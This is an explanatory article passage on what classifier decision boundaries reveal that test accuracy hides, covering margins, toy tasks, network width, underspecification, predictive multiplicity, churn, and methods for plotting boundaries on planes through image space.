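# What decision boundaries reveal about learned representations that test accuracy does not

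## What is a decision boundary, and what does test accuracy leave out?

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one class from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, the digits zero to nine, or a thousand kinds of object in a photograph. The input is a list of numbers called features, so every possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Most classifiers, including neural networks, give each class a score and return the class with the highest score. A trained classifier therefore divides the whole input space among its classes, including parts where nobody has collected an example. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the class the classifier returns changes.

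*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) writes the score of class k at input x as f_k(x). The boundary between classes i and j is the set of inputs where their scores tie, f_i(x) − f_j(x) = 0, and no third class scores higher. This equation removes one dimension, so the boundary is a curve for two features, a surface for three, and a hypersurface of dimension d − 1 for an image with d pixel values. With only two classes, a single score f(x) is enough. It is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the boundary is f(x) = 0.

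A decision region is a connected set of inputs that the classifier assigns to one class, meaning that a path can join any two points in the region without crossing the boundary. A class may have one region or several. The margin of a data point is its distance to the nearest part of the boundary, which is also the size of the smallest change to the input that changes its predicted label. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) distinguishes this input-space margin from margins that researchers measure inside a network. Here, "margin" on its own means the distance in input space.

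### The linear case

A linear classifier for two classes has the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. Its boundary is the straight line, or in more dimensions the flat hyperplane, w·x + b = 0. The shortest way there from a point x₀ runs at right angles to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the step and its length:

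step = −(f(x₀) / ‖w‖²) w

distance = |w·x₀ + b| / ‖w‖

Take w = (3, 4) and b = −10. The point (4, 2) has a score of 10, and w has length 5, so the margin is 2. The shortest step to the boundary is (−1.2, −1.6), which ends at (2.8, 0.4). Doubling w and b doubles the score to 20 but does not change the line or the margin. So a large score does not mean a large distance, and even in this simplest case more than one function has the same boundary.

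With several classes, we compare the winning class with each other class, dividing the gap between their scores by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest result is the margin. Curved boundaries generally have no such formula. *DeepFool* approximates the distance to them by repeatedly treating the boundary as flat and stepping toward it. The combined step is usually short, but it isn't guaranteed to be the shortest.

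### Toy tasks

A toy task is a small artificial classification problem, usually with two input features. Four of them recur in the literature.

The XOR problem has four points, with (0, 1) and (1, 0) in one class and (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the other. *XOR*, a benchmark file that Scott Fahlman maintained at Carnegie Mellon University, describes it as perhaps the simplest learning problem that no straight line can solve, and credits Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert with pointing out its importance. If a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive at both (0, 1) and (1, 0), then the sum of those two scores, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is also positive. The scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum, so they cannot both be negative.

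Two moons consists of two interleaving half circles, and concentric circles puts a small circle inside a large one. The Python library scikit-learn generates them with *sklearn.datasets.make_moons* and *sklearn.datasets.make_circles*, which can both add random noise to the points. Two spirals is much harder. The version in *Two Spirals*, another of Fahlman's benchmark files, has 97 points on each of two spirals that wind three times around the origin and around each other. Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock trained a network on it with 138 adjustable weights, compared with nine in a common network for XOR. Standard training needed about 20,000 passes through the data.

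These problems have little practical use in themselves, but they are useful for study because two features can be plotted on a page. Evaluating a classifier on a grid of 200 by 200 points takes 40,000 evaluations and shows its output over the whole plotted area, to within the spacing of the grid. The same spacing with ten features would take about 10²³ evaluations, and the result would have too many dimensions to draw. With two features, it is also possible to plot the response of every unit inside a network. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes TensorFlow Playground, a browser tool that trains a small network and shows a heatmap of each unit's response across a square of inputs. The classifier also assigns classes to inputs outside the square, but the picture doesn't show them.

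### How a straight cut becomes a closed curve

No straight line separates the classes in any of the four tasks. A neural network can still solve them because it first passes the raw features through hidden layers, the layers between input and output, and then applies its straight cut to the result. Each unit in a hidden layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear activation function. Common choices are the S-shaped sigmoid and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting pattern of hidden-unit activity is the network's representation of the input.

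Li, Ding and Gao (2018), in *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, split a network into two parts accordingly: a transformation h, which turns the input x into the activity of the last hidden layer, and a final layer that is linear. For two classes the score is

f(x) = w·h(x) + b

The boundary is always flat in the space of hidden activities, no matter how curved it is in the input space. Li and colleagues plotted it in both spaces for a network trained on the two-moons dataset. The boundary curves between the moons in the input plane and is a straight line in the transformed plane.

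*Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (Christopher Olah, 2014) illustrates the mechanism with a single feature. Class A occupies the interval from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1, so no single threshold separates the classes. If one hidden unit switches on above −1/2 and another above 1/2, class B inputs on the left produce the activities (0, 0), class A inputs produce (1, 0), and class B inputs on the right produce (1, 1). A straight line can then separate class A's point from the other two.

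Concentric circles need one more unit. Let class A fill a disc of radius 1/3 and class B a ring around it between radii 2/3 and 1. Each of three hidden units can switch off as the input crosses a line, and the three lines can form a triangle around the disc. The units' activities sum to 3 inside the triangle, where all three are on, and to at most 2 outside it, where at least one is off. The last layer can then separate the classes with the plane where the activities sum to 2.5, which cuts one corner off the cube of possible activities. In the input space, that plane corresponds to a closed loop around the disc. Sigmoid units switch gradually, which rounds the triangle's corners. In *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, Johnson (2018) obtained such a loop by training three hidden units on a disc and ring in TensorFlow Playground.

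ReLU units build the loop from straight segments instead, and the number of segments needed depends on the gap between the classes. If the boundary only has to avoid touching the data, a bound in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reduces to π / arccos(r₁/r₂) segments for an inner circle of radius r₁ and an outer circle of radius r₂. This gives three segments when the outer circle is twice as wide as the inner one, five at scikit-learn's default ratio of 0.8, and ten at a ratio of 0.95.

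A network with only two units per layer cannot form a closed boundary around the disc. Olah proved this by showing that a layer of two sigmoid-like units stretches and bends the plane without tearing or folding it, so the ring still surrounds the disc and no straight line separates them. If the layer's weights are degenerate, it instead flattens the plane onto a line and mixes the classes. Adding more layers of two units does not remove this limit. Johnson trained a network with six such layers, and its boundary curved almost all the way around the disc before running off the edge of the picture, leaving a narrow gap.

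Kuehn, Kuntz and Wöhrer (2026), in *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets*, call this neck a tunnel and explain it using the network's score. Inside a closed boundary, a smooth score must have a peak or a trough, where its slope is zero. A standard network no wider than its input has no such point, so its boundary cannot close. Layers that add their input to their output can avoid this restriction, depending on the relative weight of the two terms.

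The obstacle also appears in higher dimensions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) reports that, in tests on nested spheres with up to 20 features, networks no wider than the input learned unbounded regions. With two and three features, one extra unit in a single hidden layer was enough for 100% test accuracy. Width also limits how many regions a class can have. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) reports that, on a task where one class lay in separate patches, two hidden units produced little more than a straight split, while three could produce separate regions.

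### What the average discards

Olah's network with two hidden units, which could not solve the disc and ring, still labelled 80% of the points correctly. Test accuracy is the share of held-out examples that a model labels correctly. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the corresponding error as an average over an evaluation set D:

error = (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

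Here f(xᵢ) is the label the model returns and yᵢ is the correct one. For accuracy, ℓ is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, and accuracy is one minus the average of ℓ. This average is a sound estimate of the error on new inputs if the test data had no influence on the model, the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them. Much of machine learning relies on this result, but the average does not show where in the input space the errors occur.

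Suppose three of 1,000 test points fall in a tunnel through the ring and are the only ones misclassified, so accuracy is 99.7%. A closed loop with three small, separate dents, each containing one misclassified point, has the same accuracy, even though only the loop has the right overall shape. If no test points fall in the tunnel, it doesn't lower test accuracy.

Test accuracy also leaves out the distance from the data to the boundary, since a correct answer counts the same whether the margin is wide or tiny. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a network whose errors were extremely rare yet close to almost every data point. The researchers trained a ReLU network on 50 million points to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. It made no errors on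 20 million test points. They then searched for errors by moving only along the spheres, so that every input they tried was a genuine member of its class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

Test accuracy also doesn't measure what a classifier does where there is no data. Real examples, including those in the test set, tend to lie near a small part of the input space called the data manifold. Gilmer and colleagues found points more than 2 units from the centre, well outside both spheres, that their network confidently assigned to the inner one.

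The same network, trained on only 100 points in two dimensions, made no errors on the circles, and the search found no errors in the tests with fewer than 100 dimensions. A toy task with two features can show what a misplaced boundary looks like, but it can badly understate how close such a boundary may come to the data when there are hundreds of features.

### Accuracy, boundary, representation

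A network's hidden layers turn an input into a representation, its last layer turns the representation into a score, and the score determines the predicted class. Test accuracy is the fraction of test examples for which the predicted class is correct. We can therefore describe a model at three levels: its accuracy, its decision boundary and its internal representation.

A network's representation of every input and its last layer together determine its decision boundary. That boundary and the class on each side of it determine the network's accuracy on a given labelled test set. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) reason in the same direction in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, treating a boundary's geometry as directly affecting both accuracy and robustness, meaning resistance to small changes in the input. Many boundaries can divide the same test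 points equally well, so accuracy alone does not determine the boundary. Different transformations of the input, each with a suitable last layer, can also produce the same boundary, so the boundary alone does not determine the representation.

In principle, networks with the same test accuracy can have different decision boundaries, and networks with the same boundary can have different internal representations. This doesn't tell us how much trained networks actually differ, because training does not pick at random among the solutions that fit the data. Equally accurate networks might have nearly the same boundary and compute it in nearly the same way, in which case accuracy would be a fair guide to both the boundary and the representation. They might have different boundaries, in which case plotting the boundaries would show differences that accuracy misses. Or they might share a boundary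 but have different representations, which no plot of the boundary would show. Only experiments on trained networks can determine which of these happens, and the answer may depend on the kind of network.

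## How can two models with the same test accuracy draw different boundaries?

Labelled examples constrain a boundary only near the examples themselves. Suppose class A fills the rectangle with x₁ from −2 to −1 and x₂ from −1 to 1, and class B fills its mirror image, with x₁ from 1 to 2. The square between them is empty. The vertical line x₁ = 0 separates the classes perfectly, and so does the tilted line x₁ = 0.9x₂, which runs from x₁ = −0.9 at the bottom of the square to x₁ = 0.9 at the top. Both lines score 100% on any test set drawn from the two rectangles, however large.

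The lines cross at the origin, and inside the square the space between them consists of two triangles, each with a base of 0.9 and a height of 1. The triangles have a combined area of 0.9 and the square has an area of 4, so the two classifiers disagree on 22.5% of the square. Their margins differ even more. The vertical line stays at least 1 away from every data point. The tilted line comes closest to the corners (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the distance formula for linear classifiers gives

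|1 − 0.9| / √(1² + 0.9²) ≈ 0.074

The vertical lines x₁ = −0.99 and x₁ = 0.99 also have 100% test accuracy, but they disagree on a larger share of the square, 99%.

The tilted line depends on x₂, which carries no information about the class. Test accuracy cannot reveal this dependence, because inside the rectangles x₂ never changes the class the tilted line predicts. Neither line is wrong in the square, because there are no labels there. Training favours some boundaries over others, but this preference comes from the learning method, since all of them have the same test accuracy.

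### How far models that make errors can disagree

Most classifiers make some errors, which lets them disagree on the data as well as in empty space. With two classes, two models disagree on an input exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be their error rates, and let s be the share of inputs that both get wrong. The first model alone is wrong on e₁ − s of the inputs and the second alone on e₂ − s, so

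disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2s

If two models have the same error rate e, they disagree on no cases when they make exactly the same errors, and on a fraction 2e when they share none, which is possible only if e is at most 50%. Two models with 90% accuracy can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of cases. If their errors were statistically independent, both would be wrong on 1% of cases and they would disagree on 18%.

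When two models' accuracies differ slightly, the range of possible disagreement also changes slightly. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues note that a model with 90% accuracy and another with 91% can disagree on as little as 1% or as much as 19% of inputs. The upper limit is the sum of the models' error rates, e₁ + e₂. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* that this limit holds for any number of classes, since at least one model must be wrong wherever the two differ. With more than two classes, though, models can also disagree on an image they both get wrong, by giving it different wrong labels.

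*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example using the XOR problem, with 25 points at each of the four corners of a square. Each of four straight lines misclassifies a different corner and gets the other three right. All four lines have 75% accuracy, but any two disagree on 50 of the 100 points, the most possible for two binary classifiers with that accuracy. The label predicted for any point therefore depends on which line is chosen.

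### What a finite test set can certify

These bounds concern true error rates, which a test set only estimates. If a model's true error rate is e, the chance that it makes no errors on n independent examples is (1 − e)ⁿ. With 100 examples and an error rate of 3%, that chance is about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 100 examples is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. This limit falls to about 1% with 300 examples and to about three in ten million with ten million examples.

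Two models that both classify the same 100 examples correctly agree on all 100, so the same calculation limits their disagreement to about 3% of the distribution the test set came from. It doesn't limit their disagreement in the empty square, because that distribution never produces an input there.

*From Gradient Descent to Potential Theory* (Vasii, 2026) compares two classifiers on the two-moons task, with 60 training points and 300 test points. The first, which Vasii calls the geometric solution, is a kernel method. Its score is a weighted sum of 60 bumps, each centred on a training point and fading with distance. Solving 60 linear equations gives the weights that make the score match every training label. The second classifier is a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, trained for 5,000 steps. Both fit all the training points. The kernel method scored 99% on the test set and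 the network 100%.

These accuracies differ by only about three test examples. The network made no test errors, so the two classifiers disagreed only on those examples. Yet Vasii's plots show boundaries that "differ qualitatively". The models' decision scores must behave differently far from the data. Every bump fades there, so the kernel score approaches zero, while the network's hidden units saturate and its score levels off at a constant in each direction. Vasii ran one comparison and judged the boundaries by eye, so the result is an example of the effect but doesn't show how common or how large it is.

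### Perfect scores and a badly shaped ellipsoid

On their concentric-spheres task in 500 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose boundary they could write down exactly. It has one hidden layer, which squares its activities. After a suitable rotation of the input, its score is

f(z) = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

The boundary f(z) = 0 is an ellipsoid, and each α sets its width along one axis. The ellipsoid separates the inner sphere, of radius 1, from the outer one, of radius 1.3, only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. An α above 1 makes the ellipsoid cut into the inner sphere near that axis, and an α below 0.59 makes it extend past the outer sphere there.

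When the researchers trained this network on 50 million points, every α fell in the correct range. When they trained it on one million points, it made no errors on 10 million random test points from each sphere, but most of its axes were wrong (325 of 500 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). So the same kind of network learned a correct boundary from the larger training set and a badly warped one from the smaller, and testing on 20 million points did not reveal the difference.

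A random point on a high-dimensional sphere is not close to any one axis. On the inner sphere each z² averages 1/500, so the sum in the score is close to the average of the α values. If an ellipsoid has half its α values at 0.5 and half at 1.1, every axis is wrong, but the average is 0.8. A typical point on the inner sphere then scores about 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and a typical point on the outer sphere scores about 0.8 × 1.69 − 1 = 0.35, so both are on the correct side. Errors occur only at rare inner points that lean heavily toward the 1.1 axes and rare outer points that lean heavily toward the 0.5 axes. Gilmer and colleagues estimated the error rate of their warped network from its α values, and reported about 10⁻²⁰ in the text and 10⁻¹¹ in the caption, both far too small for random testing to detect.

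### Underspecification

People often train only one model, even though the same procedure could have produced others. Which one they get can depend on the random seed, a number that fixes the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

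Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

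The evidence for underspecification is the spread in accuracy across the 50 networks, since the fall in the average shows only that pixelated images are hard. If the training data had pushed every network toward the same flawed rule, all 50 should have failed to about the same degree. Instead, the training data did not determine how a network should treat pixelated images, so the outcome depended on the seed.

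### Predictive multiplicity

Underspecification describes a training procedure. Marx and colleagues start from the prediction problem and ask how much its best models disagree about individual cases. They say that a problem has predictive multiplicity if models with nearly the same accuracy give conflicting predictions. Researchers call the collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting testimony. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the comparison in 2001. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every model of a given kind that satisfies

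error(f) ≤ lowest achievable error + ε

Marx and colleagues measure disagreement within the set in two ways, both relative to a baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by replacing the baseline with a single other model from the set. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one model in the set gives a different prediction from the baseline. In the XOR example, discrepancy is 50% and ambiguity is 100%.

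On COMPAS, a dataset ProPublica used to study predictions of whether people would be arrested again, the best linear classifier had a training error of 32.7%. Another linear classifier, with an error rate at most one percentage point higher, gave 17% of people a different prediction. Across all linear classifiers within that tolerance, 44% of people could receive a different prediction, a share called ambiguity. Ambiguity also differed by race. In a related task, predicting arrest for violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

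The researchers found these figures by exhaustively searching for the models that disagreed most. When they instead trained 1,100 classifiers with a common method and varied its settings, they found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. Retraining a handful of models can therefore reveal predictive multiplicity but cannot rule it out. However, ordinary training may rarely produce some of the models in the Rashomon set.

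Models in a larger Rashomon set, the set of models that score close to the best, do not necessarily disagree more. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Changing the initial weights often left fewer networks close to the best score than changing the order of the data did, yet those networks disagreed more. An accuracy table does not show how many models could score about equally well or how much they would disagree.

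### Churn

Churn is the share of inputs on which two models give different labels. Cormier and colleagues studied it because companies regularly replace models with new versions, and changed predictions that aren't improvements can confuse users and make progress harder to measure. They also showed that churn can change while accuracy stays the same. On the Nomao dataset, they trained a second version of a linear model to stay close to the first version's correct predictions. This reduced churn by 46%, while the accuracies of the two versions stayed at 93.1% and 93.4%.

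Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained neural networks with the same design and data, then measured churn, the share of test images that two networks label differently. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks averaged 93.97% accuracy and churn was 5.72%. Churn would have been about 12% if no two networks had made errors on the same image, so they shared many of their errors. The disagreement was concentrated on difficult images. A second network gave a different label to 2.6% of the images that the first classified correctly and 54% of those it got wrong. On ImageNet, where accuracy was 76%, churn was 15.2% out of a possible 48%.

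Networks trained with the same seed can still disagree. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Bhojanapalli and colleagues gave each run the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. The resulting networks were identical when trained on CPUs, but those trained on GPUs disagreed on 3.7% of test images because tiny differences in the arithmetic accumulated during training.

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) connects churn with predictive multiplicity by treating the Rashomon set as the pool of models that might replace the current one. Retraining even once can help identify the unstable cases. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that, on chemistry data, disagreement with one extra model predicted which labels would flip after retraining better than the original model's own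 uncertainty did.

In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out that several models can agree and all be wrong. Low churn also does not mean that two networks compute the same scores. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) trained 100 small networks and compared each with the average of the others. Two of the networks had similar accuracy and similar churn relative to that average, but one scored the classes as nearly tied on many more test images.

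### Do differences matter where no data fall?

A boundary's path through empty space does not affect accuracy if every future input comes from the same distribution as the test set. The vertical and tilted lines will both keep scoring 100% as long as all inputs come from the two rectangles.

If both rectangles move half a unit toward the centre, the vertical line still labels every point correctly, but the tilted line cuts a small triangle off each rectangle and mislabels 4.4% of the points. The original test scores gave no reason to prefer one line to the other.

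D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in medical images. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only some of the random initial weights. The models' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly for the new camera. Only 287 photographs came from that camera, so chance would produce some extra variation, but a statistical test suggested that it did not explain all of it.

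More labelled data can settle some disagreements between models. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses validation examples around a test point to find and correct models that are biased in that area. But this method needs labelled examples nearby, and the empty square has none. Someone has to collect data there or decide on other grounds how the model should behave.

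The objection is weaker still if an attacker chooses inputs to cause errors. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Starting from the corner (1, 1), a change of just over 0.074 moves the point across the tilted line, while crossing the vertical line takes a change of more than 1. An attacker can use the altered point even if the original distribution would never produce it.

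How far a better boundary could prevent such attacks depends on the data. For the concentric spheres, Gilmer and colleagues proved that for any model that misclassifies a fixed fraction of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the number of dimensions n grows. Moving errors much farther away therefore requires making them much rarer. For handwritten digits, by contrast, the researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3, so the error rate alone did not force them to be that close.

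*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews later proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable for some broad families of data, but avoidable when each class occupies a sufficiently small part of the input space. For the spheres, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that needs only a modest amount of data and makes almost no errors, even on adversarial inputs. A much better boundary than the ReLU network's was therefore possible on that task, but the network's perfect test score did not reveal this.

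## How is a boundary inspected in two dimensions and in thousands?

To see a boundary, researchers have to choose inputs beyond the test set and run the classifier on them. A regular grid of inputs works for two features, but not for the 3,072 features of even a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph. Methods for images therefore examine a small part of the input space, such as a flat slice, a line or the surroundings of one photograph, and the result depends on which part they examine.

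### The grid method

With two features, plotting a boundary takes four steps:

1. Choose a range for each feature, usually the range of the data plus a border.
2. Choose a spacing, which fixes the number of grid points.
3. Query the classifier at every grid point and record the class it returns.
4. Colour each grid point by its class. The boundary passes between neighbouring points of different colours.

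The method uses only predicted labels, so it works on any classifier that can be queried, including a language model given the two coordinates in a prompt.

Halving the spacing of a two-dimensional grid roughly quadruples the number of queries. A square 12 units wide needs 14,641 queries at a spacing of 0.1 and 58,081 at 0.05. Goutham, DalferroNucci and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions*, traced the same boundary with 973 and 1,948 queries, respectively. Their method starts from one point on each side of the boundary and repeatedly halves the gap between them. It then follows the boundary in short steps, so the number of queries grows with the boundary's length instead of the plotted area. But it follows only the piece of boundary it starts on and misses any separate pieces.

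A coarse grid can hide structure or show structure that isn't there. Suppose the grid spacing is 0.1 and one class occupies a long strip that is 0.04 high and rises by 0.1 for every unit it runs to the right. The strip covers points in one row of the grid for 0.4 units, then runs between rows for 0.6 units. The plot therefore shows separate dashes, even though the class occupies a single connected region. A level strip could fall between two rows and not appear at all. A grid spacing of 0.02 would show the whole strip in both cases.

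Fitting a smooth curve to sparse samples carries the same risk. When Goutham and colleagues fitted a standard classifier to 100 random samples of a test function, the classifier produced three separate boundaries that looked very different from the true one.

The plotting window matters too. Suppose the boundary is a circle of radius 0.6 around the origin, and both features run from −0.5 to 0.5. The circle cuts off the four corners of this square, so the outer class appears as four separate patches, although they join just outside the picture. A boundary can also leave the window during training. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) repeatedly plotted a network's boundary between two cat breeds on a fixed slice as it trained. Between the 100th and 150th passes through the data, the boundary moved out of view. The later pictures show a single class, but the network still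 had a boundary elsewhere. Repeating a plot with a finer grid and a wider window is an easy check for both problems.

### Why a random slice shows little

The grid method also works on a plane through a space with thousands of dimensions, where each grid point is a complete image. Choosing the plane is difficult because a plane through randomly generated images usually contains almost no boundary.

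Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, prove a lemma that helps explain this. If a network's output cannot change too quickly as its input changes, then its output on an image of random pixels is almost always close to one fixed value, the median over all possible images. The condition on a network with n pixel values between 0 and 1 and an output f between 0 and 1 is

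|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L / √n) ‖x − y‖

The longest diagonal of the cube of possible images has length √n, so L limits how much the output can change between opposite corners. With L = 5, the output can go from 0 to 1 over a fifth of the diagonal. The lemma then implies that the output is within 0.1 of its median for more than 99% of random images with 3,072 pixel values. It guarantees nothing for two features, which is one reason toy tasks are a poor guide here.

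The proof uses the fact that in a high-dimensional cube, nearly every point is close to any set that fills half of the cube, relative to the length of the diagonal. Half of all images have an output at or below the median. Nearly every image is therefore close to one of these, and moving that short distance cannot change the output by much, so few images have an output far above the median. By the same argument, few have an output far below it.

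The lemma doesn't rule out structure far from the data, because a nearly constant output could still cross the boundary if two classes were almost tied at the median. In practice, Somepalli and colleagues found little such structure. DenseNet, a convolutional network, gave the label "bird" to all the random-pixel images they plotted. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, labelled them as frogs or automobiles.

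### A plane through three photographs

Somepalli and colleagues therefore used planes that pass through real images. They drew three images x₁, x₂ and x₃ at random from CIFAR-10 and formed the differences v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁. Subtracting from v₂ its part p that runs along v₁ gives a second direction at right angles to the first. Every point on the plane has the form

x = x₁ + a·v₁ + b·(v₂ − p)

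They queried the network on a grid of values for a and b that extended slightly beyond the images, and coloured each point by its predicted class. Points in the triangle between the three photographs are weighted averages of them, so a point might be 50% airplane, 30% frog and 20% bird. These blends are closer to the data manifold than random pixels are, but they are not real photographs, and many have no correct label.

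The researchers trained seven kinds of network three times each, with different random seeds, and plotted their decision regions on the same plane. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, had similar regions. The vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, another patch-based network, consistently had an automobile region that the convolutional networks lacked. Fully connected networks had more complex and fragmented regions than any other kind. Networks of the same kind usually had similar regions across seeds.

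Somepalli and colleagues checked these impressions with a reproducibility score, the share of points on such planes that two networks assign to the same class. They used 500 planes with 2,500 points each, or 1.25 million queries per network. The score is one minus churn, with churn measured on blends of images instead of the test set. The table shows the score beside test accuracy for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) alone and with SGD plus sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which favours solutions whose loss barely changes when the weights change slightly.

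| Network | Agreement, SGD | Accuracy, SGD | Agreement, SGD + SAM | Accuracy, SGD + SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.74% | 95.30% | 87.22% | 95.68% |
| VGG | 80.92% | 93.13% | 84.21% | 93.90% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.51% | 82.04% | 68.06% | 82.18% |
| Vision transformer | 75.13% | 75.49% | 75.19% | 74.72% |

ResNet-18 has the highest accuracy and the highest agreement, but more accurate models do not always have higher agreement. When trained with SGD, the vision transformer is 6.6 percentage points less accurate than MLP-Mixer, yet the share of the plane on which two copies agree is 8.6 points higher for the transformer. Adding SAM slightly lowers the transformer's accuracy without lowering its agreement.

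Two copies of ResNet-18 disagree on about 16% of the points between photographs. The CIFAR-10 networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained disagreed on only 5.72% of test images, though they were slightly less accurate. The comparison is rough because the training set-ups differed, but it suggests that networks disagree much more often between photographs than on them.

The score matched the visual impression across different types of network. Convolutional networks had very similar decision regions, whether or not they had skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. The widest of these networks in the study was the most reproducible. Training one network to imitate another's outputs usually made their regions more similar.

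ResNet-18 and the vision transformer had test accuracies of 95.30% and 75.49%, so they must disagree on at least 19.8% of test images. Somepalli and colleagues conclude that the two networks make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries, and these accuracies do not support the first claim. The transformer was also small, with six layers, and was trained only on CIFAR-10. The comparison shows that these trained networks had different boundaries, but it doesn't show how much transformers and convolutional networks would differ at equal accuracy.

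### Fragments near the interpolation threshold

Somepalli and colleagues also used these planes to find a change that test accuracy can miss. They trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths (the standard width is 64), and in one set of runs they mislabeled 20% of the training images. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a peak at width 10, then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network is just large enough to fit nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones.

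At width 10, the plots broke up into many small regions. The fragmentation score is the number of connected regions on a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes. It peaked near the threshold, where agreement between networks trained from different seeds fell. Very narrow and very wide networks had fewer regions and higher agreement.

The wide networks fitted almost all the wrong labels too, but with far fewer fragments, so most of the fragments at width 10 were unnecessary for fitting the data. Beyond the threshold, the average distance from a wrongly labelled image to the edge of its region, measured in random directions, grew with width while test error fell. Both findings are evidence against the idea that each wrongly labelled image needs its own small region and that these regions cause the extra test errors.

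With clean labels, test error had no comparable peak, but fragmentation still peaked, at around width 7, and agreement between seeds still dipped. The boundary plots showed an instability that was not visible in the error curve.

### Exact boundaries on a slice

These 2022 results depend on sampled points, so they can miss anything narrower than the grid spacing. Later work removed this limitation for some networks by computing the boundary exactly. A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear. Within a region of inputs where no unit switches on or off, its score is a linear function of the input, so any boundary there is flat. Computing the exact boundary means finding these regions and solving a linear equation in each.

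Take two features and two hidden units, with the score

f(x) = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1

The lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, where the units switch, divide the plane into four pieces. When both features are positive, the boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 1. When only x₁ is positive, it is x₁ = 1, and when only x₂ is positive, it is x₂ = 1. When both are negative, the score is always −1, so there is no boundary there. Together, these pieces form a segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with one ray running down from the first point and another running left from the second.

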